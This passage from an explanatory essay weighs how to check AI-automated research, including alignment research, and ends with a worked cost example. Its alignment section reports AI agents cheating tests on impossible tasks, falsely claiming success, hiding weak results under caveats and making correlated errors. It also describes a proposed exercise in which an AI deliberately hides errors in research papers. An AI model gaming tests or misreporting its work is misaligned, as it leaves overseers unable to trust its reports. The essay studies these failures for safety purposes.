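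Chan and colleagues focus mainly on AI companies that use AI for their own research. Automation could narrow the gap there by giving researchers more time for review. AI agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. But automation could widen the gap if researchers lose their detailed knowledge of the code or the company employs fewer of them.

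*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from AI projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. This difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

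A low review rate doesn't show how many defects get through. One measure Chan and colleagues propose is the share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, grouped by how much oversight it received. If a company's reviewers concentrate on the riskiest changes, the reviewed code may have more defects than the rest, and review will look harmful. The company could avoid this by choosing some changes at random for a thorough review.

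### Empirical research

Anyone with the equipment can repeat an experiment, but repeating it doesn't show whether it was worth doing. The two agent-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues sent to specialists failed mainly on this kind of judgement. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the original authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours of a six-day project and spent less than half of their budget for model use.

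AI reviewers had noticed many of the faults that the specialists later found. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviews never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. These reviews are a hopeful sign for AI-assisted checking, but both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them. A proper test would include good papers.

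In-depth grading is expensive, so some developers have submitted AI-written papers to ordinary peer review instead. Peer review is unreliable even for human work. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

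A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a bad paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, for example, a developer who submitted 20 of them would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. An announced acceptance is therefore weak evidence of research ability unless the developer reveals how many papers it submitted.

### Forecasts, strategy and conceptual work

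Almost anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known, but people can't learn much about a forecaster from one forecast. They need many outcomes to tell whether events rated at 90% happen about 90% of the time, as with the laboratory head's predictions of the model's success.

A person can test weekly forecasts within months, but if she waits to test ten-year forecasts, the model will be long out of date when the results arrive. She can also test a model without waiting by asking it about events that happened after its training data ends, as long as it can't look up the answers. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment of roughly this kind, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and in some cases beat human experts. This is useful evidence about choosing research ideas, but it doesn't show that the same systems can predict wars or recessions.

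Waiting to see what happens is a poor way to test forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one model estimates a 1% chance of a disaster each year and another estimates 0.1%. The chance of a decade without the disaster is about 90% if the first estimate is right and 99% if the second is, so ten years without one would hardly help people choose between them.

Long-range strategy has the same delay. A company that follows an AI's ten-year plan may do well for other reasons, and it will never see what a different plan would have achieved. Managers can ask for predictions they can test within a few months, but a plan can meet all its early targets and still fail.

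In conceptual research, such as philosophy, there may never be an outcome to check an answer against. People can only think about an argument and debate it, and experts often still disagree afterwards.

### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. It is the hardest case because it combines all these kinds of work and because some of its conclusions are about systems that may be too dangerous to release as a test.

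#### Carlsmith's case for optimism

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it:

- *"Number go up" work* has a clear score to improve, such as how often a model cheats on programming tests.
- *Normal science* has no single score, but people can test an interpretation of one experiment with another experiment.
- *Conceptual research* depends on thought and argument. Examples in alignment are overall safety plans and theories of how an AI might become dangerous.

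Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating work that can be scored and work that resembles normal science. A score lets developers train an AI directly and see whether it is improving. Normal science is harder to evaluate, but people have a good record of evaluating it, which he attributes to experiments and formal methods such as mathematics. Disagreements are harder to settle in fields with less access to these tools, such as economics.

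He also expects companies to put great effort into evaluating AI's work in fields like biology, because good evaluation would be valuable there too. The methods they develop may carry over to alignment. At first, researchers only need AI that matches the best human experts, and people already judge work at that level.

He worries more about conceptual research, because people have a weak record of judging it and disagree even about which existing alignment research is good. He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to test and improve ways of checking the conceptual work.

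A score can still be misleading. The best weak-to-strong training method from Anthropic's agents scored almost perfectly but brought no significant improvement in the company's commercial training system. Carlsmith's optimism is best justified when someone can test a claim on the system it describes before anyone relies on that system.

#### Why undetected errors could be worse

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute are less optimistic in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider AI systems that make mistakes in their research but do not deliberately sabotage it. They worry about the overall safety assessment, in which people or AI systems combine many results to judge whether the next model secretly pursues goals of its own.

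Human research also contains errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments eventually showed otherwise. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why errors may be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Carlsmith's essay was written a year earlier, but parts of it can be used in reply.

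If developers use human judgements to train AIs to do research, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss. The experiment in which such training made wrong answers more convincing supports this. The effect should be weaker where developers reward work based on experiments or formal proofs, as in most of the research Carlsmith hopes to automate first. But people still have to judge what the experiments show about the next model.

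**Unfamiliar mistakes.** An AI may make errors that no human would, so reviewers don't look for them. An agent writing a test might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Once somebody notices such a mistake, a program can check all later work for it, and the detailed logs that AI agents leave make this easier. This doesn't help with kinds of mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

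**Arguments people can't follow.** A safety argument for a very advanced AI may rely on concepts that humans don't understand. Carlsmith's plan delays this problem because it starts with research at the level of human experts. People could also refuse to rely on any argument they can't follow. That would be safer, but it could rule out some correct solutions, and a company racing competitors might not accept the delay.

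**Shared errors.** Copies of one model have the same training and may all make the same mistake. As an invented example, suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is dangerous. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of danger falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and together provide no more evidence than one, it falls only to 33%. Each paper could be correct within its scope, but the company would still badly underestimate the danger if it treated them as independent.

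Human researchers share assumptions too. A company could use models from several developers to reduce shared mistakes, but this may not help enough, because Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes even across developers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that methods from forecasting and safety engineering could help map which pieces of evidence depend on one another.

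They add that AI can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI tools could do more of the reviewing, but those tools may share the researchers' errors.

#### Where they disagree

Carlsmith and the Institute's researchers agree that a safety assessment is partly conceptual and that agents can already do useful experimental work. They differ mainly on how much experimental alignment research depends on judgements that no one can test before a system's release. Even a seemingly clear task like red-teaming a model requires someone to decide which behaviours to look for and whether the test resembles real use.

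Current agents make the kinds of error that worry the Institute. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts, according to the companies' own reports. People caught these errors, and the specialists in the study by Kirgis and colleagues easily saw what was wrong with the agents' papers. This evidence supports Carlsmith's view for today's systems, but it can't show what will happen when agents make fewer obvious mistakes.

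Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one team tells an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The share of errors the second team misses would be a false acceptance rate for alignment research. The result would still depend on whether the planted errors resemble the ones agents make by accident.

### Work through one decision

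Suppose the laboratory head must decide whether the model or her staff should design the four-month project. The numbers in this example are invented.

She begins with 20 unpublished experiments that each took less than a day to design. The model and her staff write new designs for them, and a senior colleague who knows how the original experiments turned out grades the designs without being told who wrote them. The colleague judges 18 of the model's designs sound and 15 of her staff's. The model's lead could be chance, but she can let it design such short experiments because mistakes in them do little harm and show up quickly.

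She then measures a project's difficulty by how long a person takes to design it. On ten past projects that took a week or more to design, five of the model's designs are sound, compared with seven of her staff's, so the model does not keep its lead on longer designs. The four-month project would take a scientist two weeks to design, which puts it near the hard end of what she has measured. She predicts a 50% chance of a good plan from the model and 70% from her staff, though both figures may be too high.

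She can check a plan with the $4,000 expert review, the two-week opening experiment, or both. She tests her reviewers on old plans with known results. The reviewers catch half of the bad plans written by her staff but only 30% of those written by the model, and they reject 10% of good plans from either source. She estimates from past projects that the two-week experiment would stop 80% of bad plans without stopping any good ones.

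A good plan is worth $100,000 to the laboratory after all costs except design and review. A bad one loses $120,000 if it runs to the end and $14,000 if the early experiment stops it. A plan that the reviewers reject earns nothing. Her staff's time to design the project costs $8,000, and the model's costs almost nothing. With the early experiment and no review,

average gain = chance of a good plan × $100,000 − chance of a bad plan × (0.8 × $14,000 + 0.2 × $120,000) − design cost

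The table shows the average gain for each choice, to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Check | Staff design the project | Model designs the project |
|---|---|---|
| None | $26,000 | −$10,000 |
| Expert review | $33,000 | −$1,000 |
| Two-week experiment | $51,000 | $32,000 |
| Both | $46,000 | $29,000 |

Her staff should design the project and start with the two-week experiment. She should skip the expert review, because the experiment already stops most bad plans and the reviewers would reject some good ones.

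The model would become the better choice if its chance of producing a good plan rose above about 64%. That is six points below her staff's chance, but the model saves $8,000 in design time. Even an early experiment that stopped every bad plan would leave her staff ahead by about $15,000, because more of their plans are good.

Ten projects are too few to be sure that the model is below the threshold, because the 95% confidence interval for five successes out of ten runs from about 24% to 76%. But keeping her staff on the design costs her only $8,000 per project if the model is as good as they are, while switching to the model would cost her about $19,000 if its true success rate is 50%. She should therefore keep her staff on the design for now and give the same long projects to the next model. She would need about 50 long projects to tell a 50% success rate from 64% with reasonable confidence,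 so she may have to share records with other laboratories.
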